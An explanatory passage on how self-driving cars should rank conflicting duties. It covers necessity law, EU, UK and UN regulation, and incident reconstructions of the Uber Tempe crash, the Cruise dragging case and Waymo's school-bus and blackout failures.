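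The commission also compares the software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but a manufacturer that did everything reasonable to minimise such risks is not liable. BMVI applies this to automated systems in general. The comparison works well for sensor faults and for collisions that no braking could prevent, but less well for a car that steers into B, because the software is doing exactly what its designers programmed it to do.

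A cautious company in Germany would therefore have its cars brake hard in their lane and swerve only when the way around is clear. That policy carries the least legal risk, but it may not always minimize injuries.

### Necessity in the common law

The best-known English case on necessity began in 1884, when the yacht *Mignonette* sank and left its crew of four in a small boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and the three survivors ate him. A ship rescued them a few days later.

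The court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. It held that necessity did not justify killing an innocent person, partly because nobody could fairly compare the value of lives. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. The outcome resembles the German approach, in which the killing is wrong but the people who did it deserve some mercy.

A self-driving car does not use its victims the way Dudley and Stephens used Parker. If it swerves to avoid A and hits B, A benefits no more than if the space had been empty. A closer case might be the English Court of Appeal's decision in 2000 to let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one. But the weaker twin could not have survived long anyway and her body was draining her sister's strength, whereas B is in no danger and threatens nobody.

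In theory, the necessity defense is broader in American law. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, allows someone to break the law to avoid a greater harm and, unlike section 34, doesn't require that harm to be substantially greater. Its drafters accepted that this could justify killing one person to save several. Under that standard, the difference between 32 and 24 km/h might be enough to defend swerving. However, many states have adopted narrower versions, and some exclude intentional killing.

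The code also denies the necessity defence to someone who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency, if the charge is based on recklessness or negligence. If 50 km/h was too fast for the street, choosing the milder collision would not excuse the speed.

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio applies this body of law to cars in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017). He stresses that necessity involves more than minimising harm. Courts distinguish between justifying an act and excusing the person who did it, generally forbid intentional killing except in self-defence, and doubt that all goods can be measured on one scale. They also consider what the people involved owed one another.

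In an American case from 1842, the crew of an overloaded lifeboat threw passengers into the sea to keep it afloat. The judge told the jury that the crew owed the passengers a duty, so sailors who were not needed to run the boat had to give up their places first. He thought people with equal claims should draw lots. A driverless taxi company owes its passengers a similar duty of care, but its cars have no crew who could give up their places, and pedestrians never agreed to take part in the trip.

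### The duty to rescue

The common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown usually commits no crime, although parents, carers and people who caused the danger do have to help. In Germany, however, Section 323c of the Criminal Code makes it a crime for anyone to fail to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident.

The difference does not affect A, because the car is the source of the danger. It matters more for the parked car that could roll into the path of a runaway van. In most American states, a company would probably not be liable just because its car stayed where it was. Even in Germany, the duty falls on people, not cars, so a prosecutor would need to identify someone, such as a remote supervisor, who knew about the danger and could reasonably have acted.

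### Sudden emergencies and software

American courts often apply the sudden emergency doctrine, under which a driver who faces an unexpected danger they did not create only has to act as a reasonable person might in the same emergency. A human driver might therefore not be negligent whether they swerved to avoid A and hit B or braked and hit A. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on this doctrine, because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already accounts for the circumstances.

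The doctrine helps a self-driving car company much less, because its engineers had time to think about how the car should respond. A pedestrian stepping into the road is one of the most predictable emergencies in driving. The company can still point out that the car had only ten metres in which to stop.

In *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), the legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney examines the company's position and how civil and criminal law might treat what he calls a crash-optimization algorithm, the software that decides what to hit. One possible claim is battery, which means intentionally making harmful contact with someone. In American law, intent can include knowing that the contact is substantially certain to happen.

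B could argue that the company knew its software would steer some of its cars into people like B. The company would reply that it knew nothing about B in particular, and it probably has the better argument. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, recommends limiting this kind of intent to cases where the defendant knows that harm to a particular person or a small group is nearly certain. Without that limit, the law would treat anyone who built a large bridge as intending the construction accidents they could predict from statistics.

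A claim that the software's design was defective is more promising. In many states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm. If the car brakes in its lane, A can point to software that would have swerved and caused a milder injury, but if it swerves, B can point to software that would have stayed in its lane. The company could face a plausible claim either way. Its best defence would be evidence that its policy reduces injuries across all the situations its cars encounter.

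### The rules in late 2026

National and international regulators have written rules for whole automated driving systems. Only some of these rules rank one duty above another:

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Ranking of duties |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | In force | Partial |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Partial |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but the full system is not yet in place | None in the draft principles |
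| UN Regulation No. 185 | Awaiting final adoption | Overall safety standard |
| US federal vehicle safety standards | In force, mainly for vehicles and equipment | None for choosing between collisions |

**European Union.** The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, resemble section 1e. They give the highest priority to protecting human life and forbid weighing people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. The protection of people outside the car also must not be "subordinated" to that of people inside it. In the hillside example, the car could not put its passenger ahead of the children, but it would not have to put the children first, because treating everyone equally also satisfies the rule.

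Under the rules, the car should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. This could conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, since a frail pedestrian is more vulnerable than a healthy one. The most sensible reading is that the car may treat pedestrians differently from people in vehicles but may not compare one pedestrian's age or health with another's. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner makes roughly the same distinction.

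For A and B, the most relevant EU requirement is to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. This appears to favour the slower impact, and the requirements give B no extra protection for being uninvolved. But EU approval does not replace national criminal law, so a German manufacturer could face an EU requirement that appears to favour swerving and a criminal doctrine that may forbid it.

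The EU has limited most of these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit for cars that park themselves at very low speed, but it does not change the requirements about unavoidable harm.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall.

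The government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September. The principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, keeping control, behaving predictably and interacting safely with emergency services. The minister must consider them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but they are not ranked by priority.

The draft could support either choice in the two-pedestrian case. Principle 6 favours swerving, because it says a car should seek to minimise the potential for harm when risks occur, while Principle 5 favours staying in lane, because it says a car should behave predictably. The draft doesn't rank the principles, so the company has to decide which takes priority. The government left explainability out because it thought other parts of the system could deal with it better, so the principles alone would not make companies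 reveal how they had decided.

Principle 6 addresses Goodall's worry about shifting risk from one group to another. Under it, a car should avoid any "disproportionate increase" in risk to any group of road users, even if the car makes the roads safer on average. The draft does not define "disproportionate" or set a numerical target. The government argues that there is too little driving data from British roads to test such a target.

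The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, earlier considered a standard based on fault, under which a car would have to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. They also considered the standards of a competent and careful driver and an average human driver. The government chose the competent and careful driver because it is a higher bar than the average, which includes drunk or distracted drivers. The full system should be ready by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

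**United Nations.** *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

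The regulation's general standard is that a car must be at least as safe overall as a competent and careful human driver, but this standard does not rank duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe).

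Manufacturers have considerable freedom in applying the "competent and careful driver" standard. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lets them explain how they define such a driver and doesn't presume that any one approach is best. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering using as its benchmark a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This benchmark is useful for ordinary driving, but examiners have no agreed answer about A and B.

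In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Neither the standards nor the recall power depends on ranking possible victims.

The other UN text, a global technical regulation, is designed for countries such as the United States. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether its requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with American standards and how they might affect innovation. A country in the underlying agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting such a regulation, but it can decline to adopt it if it gives the UN its reasons. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous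 Vehicles* (2026) notes that the text also relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance measures. Even if the United States adopted it in full, a dispute over whether the car should have hit A or B would probably still go to a state court.

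## Where have conflicting instructions caused trouble on real roads?

The incidents below involved mild instructions, such as not braking for false alarms and not blocking traffic, and none forced a car to choose between two people. Even so, one left a pedestrian dead and another left a pedestrian badly injured. These incidents are also harder to classify than the examples so far, because a car that incorrectly detects what is around it may find a rule conflict where there is none or miss a real one.

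### Braking for danger and ignoring false alarms

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and the operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

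For the first few seconds, the problem was perception. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits.

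With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally predicted that she would be in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. This counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the software did in an emergency:

1. It held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over.
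2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact milder.

These steps worked poorly together. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second's delay would usually make it worse. The second step could therefore help only if the hazard had moved or the first estimate had been wrong. In Tempe, the software reached the third step 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

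Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Goodall's example of the flying pass showed that this danger is real. When the car is unsure, "brake for danger" and "do not brake for false alarms" conflict. But a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second, and once the software had confirmed that the hazard was real, the risk of a false alarm was no longer a reason to brake gently.

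Even without the delay, the car would have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, because a limit on how quickly braking could build up meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the emergency began, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. The limit makes sense for a comfortable ride, but not when the car is about to hit someone.

In the two-pedestrian case, a car running Uber's software would hit A at 50 km/h instead of 32 km/h, because it would reach A in about 0.7 seconds, before the software's one-second delay ended.

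The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. The software also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance system during automated tests. The NTSB criticised Uber's oversight of its operators, including its decision to remove the second person from each test car. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make the impact less severe.

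### Clearing the road and staying still

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car braked for a pedestrian and then moved when it should have stayed still. It belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.

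| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
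| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. If the spinning wheel had not triggered a stop, it might have gone on for 100 feet.

The conflicting instructions were to clear the road after a collision and to stay still in case someone was hurt. Clearing the road makes sense after a scrape between two cars, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but staying still matters much more if someone may be under the wheels. Cruise's software pulled the car over because it had classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the woman first.

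The wrong diagnosis came from a failure of perception. The software relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. After that, it braked for "occupied space" in the car's path without identifying what was there. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never identified them as part of a person.

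Besides better perception, another possible remedy was to have the car wait for remote staff. The software had braked because the unidentified object might be a pedestrian or cyclist, but after hitting it, the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have delayed the traffic behind by a few seconds. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have led its engineers to favour moving quickly, which is plausible, though he doesn't claim to have proof.

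The car had made a milder version of the same mistake before the crash. As the woman first crossed its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in 2.6 seconds. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach someone in a crosswalk, and slowing would have given the car more time to react to anything unexpected. The software was tracking her correctly at this point, so the conflict was between making progress and driving cautiously. The car could also have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane.

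Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. The new software kept a car stationary after a crash like this one, so it changed which of the two instructions took priority as well as how the car classified the crash.

The incident also shows how misleading the term "minimal risk condition" can be. Cruise's car was pulling over to reach one. Koopman points out that the engineering standard defining the term requires only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if that risk is not the lowest available. The definition does not cover harm the car might do to someone while reaching that state. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

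A Waymo car followed roughly that advice after it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. A remote worker called emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The child had minor injuries and had already walked to the kerb, so the situation was easier than the one in San Francisco. US regulators are still examining the crash, and NHTSA says it will look at the car's response after the impact as well as its speed near the school.

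### Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are off. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how its software could put the wrong instruction first. Its cars are supposed to wait for school buses, but they also try not to hold up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as holding up that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

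In most of these encounters, the two instructions probably didn't conflict. A bus that has stopped to pick up children isn't trying to move, so a waiting car doesn't delay it. Waymo's cars had already been avoiding holding up priority vehicles, but the problem appeared only after an August software release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions created false conflicts, which the cars then resolved by giving priority to the wrong instruction. Correct predictions would have prevented most of these conflicts, and with the right priority, a car that predicted wrongly would at worst have kept waiting.

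Sometimes the conflict may have been real, for example if a city bus was stuck behind the Waymo car. The car would still have had to wait for the children, because the bus would have had to wait for them too.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated the cars between November 5 and 17 so that they no longer rank getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That is a strong record, but an average over all driving is weak evidence of how the cars behave in the few moments when children are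 crossing to a bus.

The incidents continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

1. The car stopped in the opposite lanes, facing the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.
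2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. After a fourth vehicle had passed, the worker answered "No".
5. The car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, one was Waymo's and the other five had local drivers. The Waymo car had stopped correctly before a person gave it false information, so the failure did not come from how it ranked its instructions. Its uncertainty about the signals contributed, because that was what made it request help.

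In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, known as a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (Thomas, 2026) dates it to November 6 and says it covers cars with the company's fifth-generation driving system. Most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), school officials recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

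NHTSA has not yet said why the violations continued. The cars might still have followed the old priority in some situations or failed to recognise the signals, or remote workers might have given more wrong answers. Each problem would need a different remedy, since a new ranking would not have changed what happened on January 12 and better cameras would not have prevented the incidents that Waymo described in its recall.

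### Checking when unsure and keeping traffic moving

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars were supposed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes the company's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sent so many requests at once that they created a backlog. Some cars then waited for an answer while traffic built up around them.

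On this account, the cars detected that the lights were out, but the instruction to check when unsure conflicted with the instruction not to block traffic. The conflict became worse as more cars checked. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait six minutes for an answer. If only 90 arrived each minute, hardly any car would wait long. A rule that causes no trouble for one car, or on an ordinary day, can therefore block streets when a whole fleet follows it at once.

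Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology at Stanford University. To clear the street, someone might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

It is harder to say how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes most of it to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. That is probably right, since human drivers also struggled at junctions without lights, but this is the company's own assessment and includes no figure for the delay Waymo's cars added.

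Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then planned an update that, according to Smart Cities Dive, gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. With that information, a car has less reason to send remote workers a request about each dark signal. This seems a better remedy than hiring more remote workers, because requests will always peak during widespread failures.

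### Getting out of the way of emergency crews

A few minutes' delay matters more when it holds up a fire engine. Koopman reports that numerous incidents, including interference with emergency crews, had caused tension between Cruise and San Francisco before the October 2023 crash. In August that year, a week after a state regulator gave Cruise its latest approval, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. Another regulator then asked the company to cut back its operations.

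A car that stops because it is unsure can easily block people who need to get through. Koopman does not reconstruct these incidents one by one, so readers cannot tell from his account which of them were rule conflicts. A car might fail to recognise a fire engine, or it might recognise one and stop anyway because it has no safe way to move aside. Better detection of sirens and flashing lights would help only in the first case. In the second, engineers would have to let the car do something it normally avoids, such as rolling over a stop line.

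The rule "get out of the way of emergency crews" also needs exceptions. Eight minutes after the Cruise crash, emergency crews at the scene asked the company's remote staff to keep the car where it was so that they could free the woman. If the car had moved to clear the road for them, it would have hurt her again. What crews need depends on what they are doing, and often only they know what they need.

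### Who has the last word?

Gerdes and Thornton write that every self-driving car they knew of had a "big red button", an emergency switch that hands control back to a human driver. The button gives human commands the highest priority, whereas Asimov's laws rank obedience below protecting people. They ask whether it is ethical for a car to hand over control when it predicts that a collision is about to injure someone.

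A self-driving car can sense in every direction and probably sees better in the dark than a person, while a person can draw on experience to understand what is going on. But someone who has been doing something else may not understand the situation in time to react. Some aircraft systems give the pilot the final say, and others give it to the computer. Gerdes and Thornton think the choice for self-driving cars will depend on whether society sees them as more capable cars or as robots with responsibilities of their own.

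The Tempe crash gives good reason to doubt handovers. The operator could take control at any time by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An operator who can override the car in theory may not have time to do so, so the car should keep braking until the person actually takes over.

A driverless taxi has nobody ready to take over, but it can still receive orders from a passenger, a remote worker or a police officer. It would be reasonable to treat an order to stop differently from an order to go, because an unnecessary stop usually costs people only some time, while a car that goes when it shouldn't may hit someone. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, it should obey but still brake for a pedestrian the officer hasn't noticed. A passenger's order to hurry shouldn't make the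 car drive into a crowd.

Remote workers need a similar limit, even when they are only answering questions. Suppose a car estimates a 70 percent chance that a school bus has its signals on, and remote workers give the right answer 95 percent of the time. If the worker answers "No", there is still an 11 percent chance that the signals are on:

*0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11*

That is far too high for driving past a bus that may be loading children, when waiting would take perhaps a minute. The car should ask a second person or stay where it is until its own sensors confirm the first person's answer. NTSB has not reported the Waymo car's level of confidence on January 12, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a company that knows its workers' error rate could do the calculation with real numbers. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns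 about how self-driving companies use remote workers.

Orders to stop can't always come first either. If a passenger feels ill and presses the stop button while the car is crossing a railway line, the car should clear the tracks before it stops. If a remote worker halts every car in a district because of a software fault, some of those cars will be in junctions or in front of fire stations, and they should move clear before stopping too. A safer command would be "stop at the next place where you will not endanger or block anyone", with a separate option to stop immediately when something is under the car or directly ahead of it.

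A car also has to identify who is giving it orders at the scene. If anyone in a high-visibility jacket could direct it, pranksters and thieves would soon learn to do so. A request to stay still needs less checking than a request to move, because a false request to stay still usually does less damage. For requests to move, a firefighter could speak to a remote worker through the car, as the crew did after the Cruise crash. This requires a quick answer, which the company may not be able to promise during a power cut.

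### When is it safe to stop?

Engineers have good reasons to make stopping the default. A stationary car can't run into anyone and doesn't need to predict what other people will do. If the Uber car had braked hard as soon as it detected something in the road it could not identify, the woman would probably have lived. If the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged anyone.

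Braking and staying stopped are different decisions. Braking just before a collision almost always helps because it makes the impact slower. Whether the car should then stay where it is depends on what is around it, how long it will be there and how many other cars are doing the same. Stopping for five seconds after a crash does very little harm, but stopping for ten minutes in a junction can keep an ambulance from a patient, who may be several streets away and beyond the range of the car's sensors.

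Planners can account for this by scoring the places where a car might stop. A parking space should score better than a traffic lane, and a traffic lane better than a junction or a railway line. The score for staying in a bad place should get worse with time, so that a car which has waited several minutes for a remote worker will cross an empty junction on its own. After a collision, the rule against moving while someone may be underneath the car should outrank these scores.

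German law leaves less room for this, because section 1e requires a stopped car to wait for a human supervisor's approval before it breaks a traffic rule to continue. Waiting works when a van is blocking a quiet street. But if an ambulance is waiting behind the car, or hundreds of cars need a supervisor at once, stopping is no longer the safe default, and the car needs an instruction it can follow before a supervisor responds.
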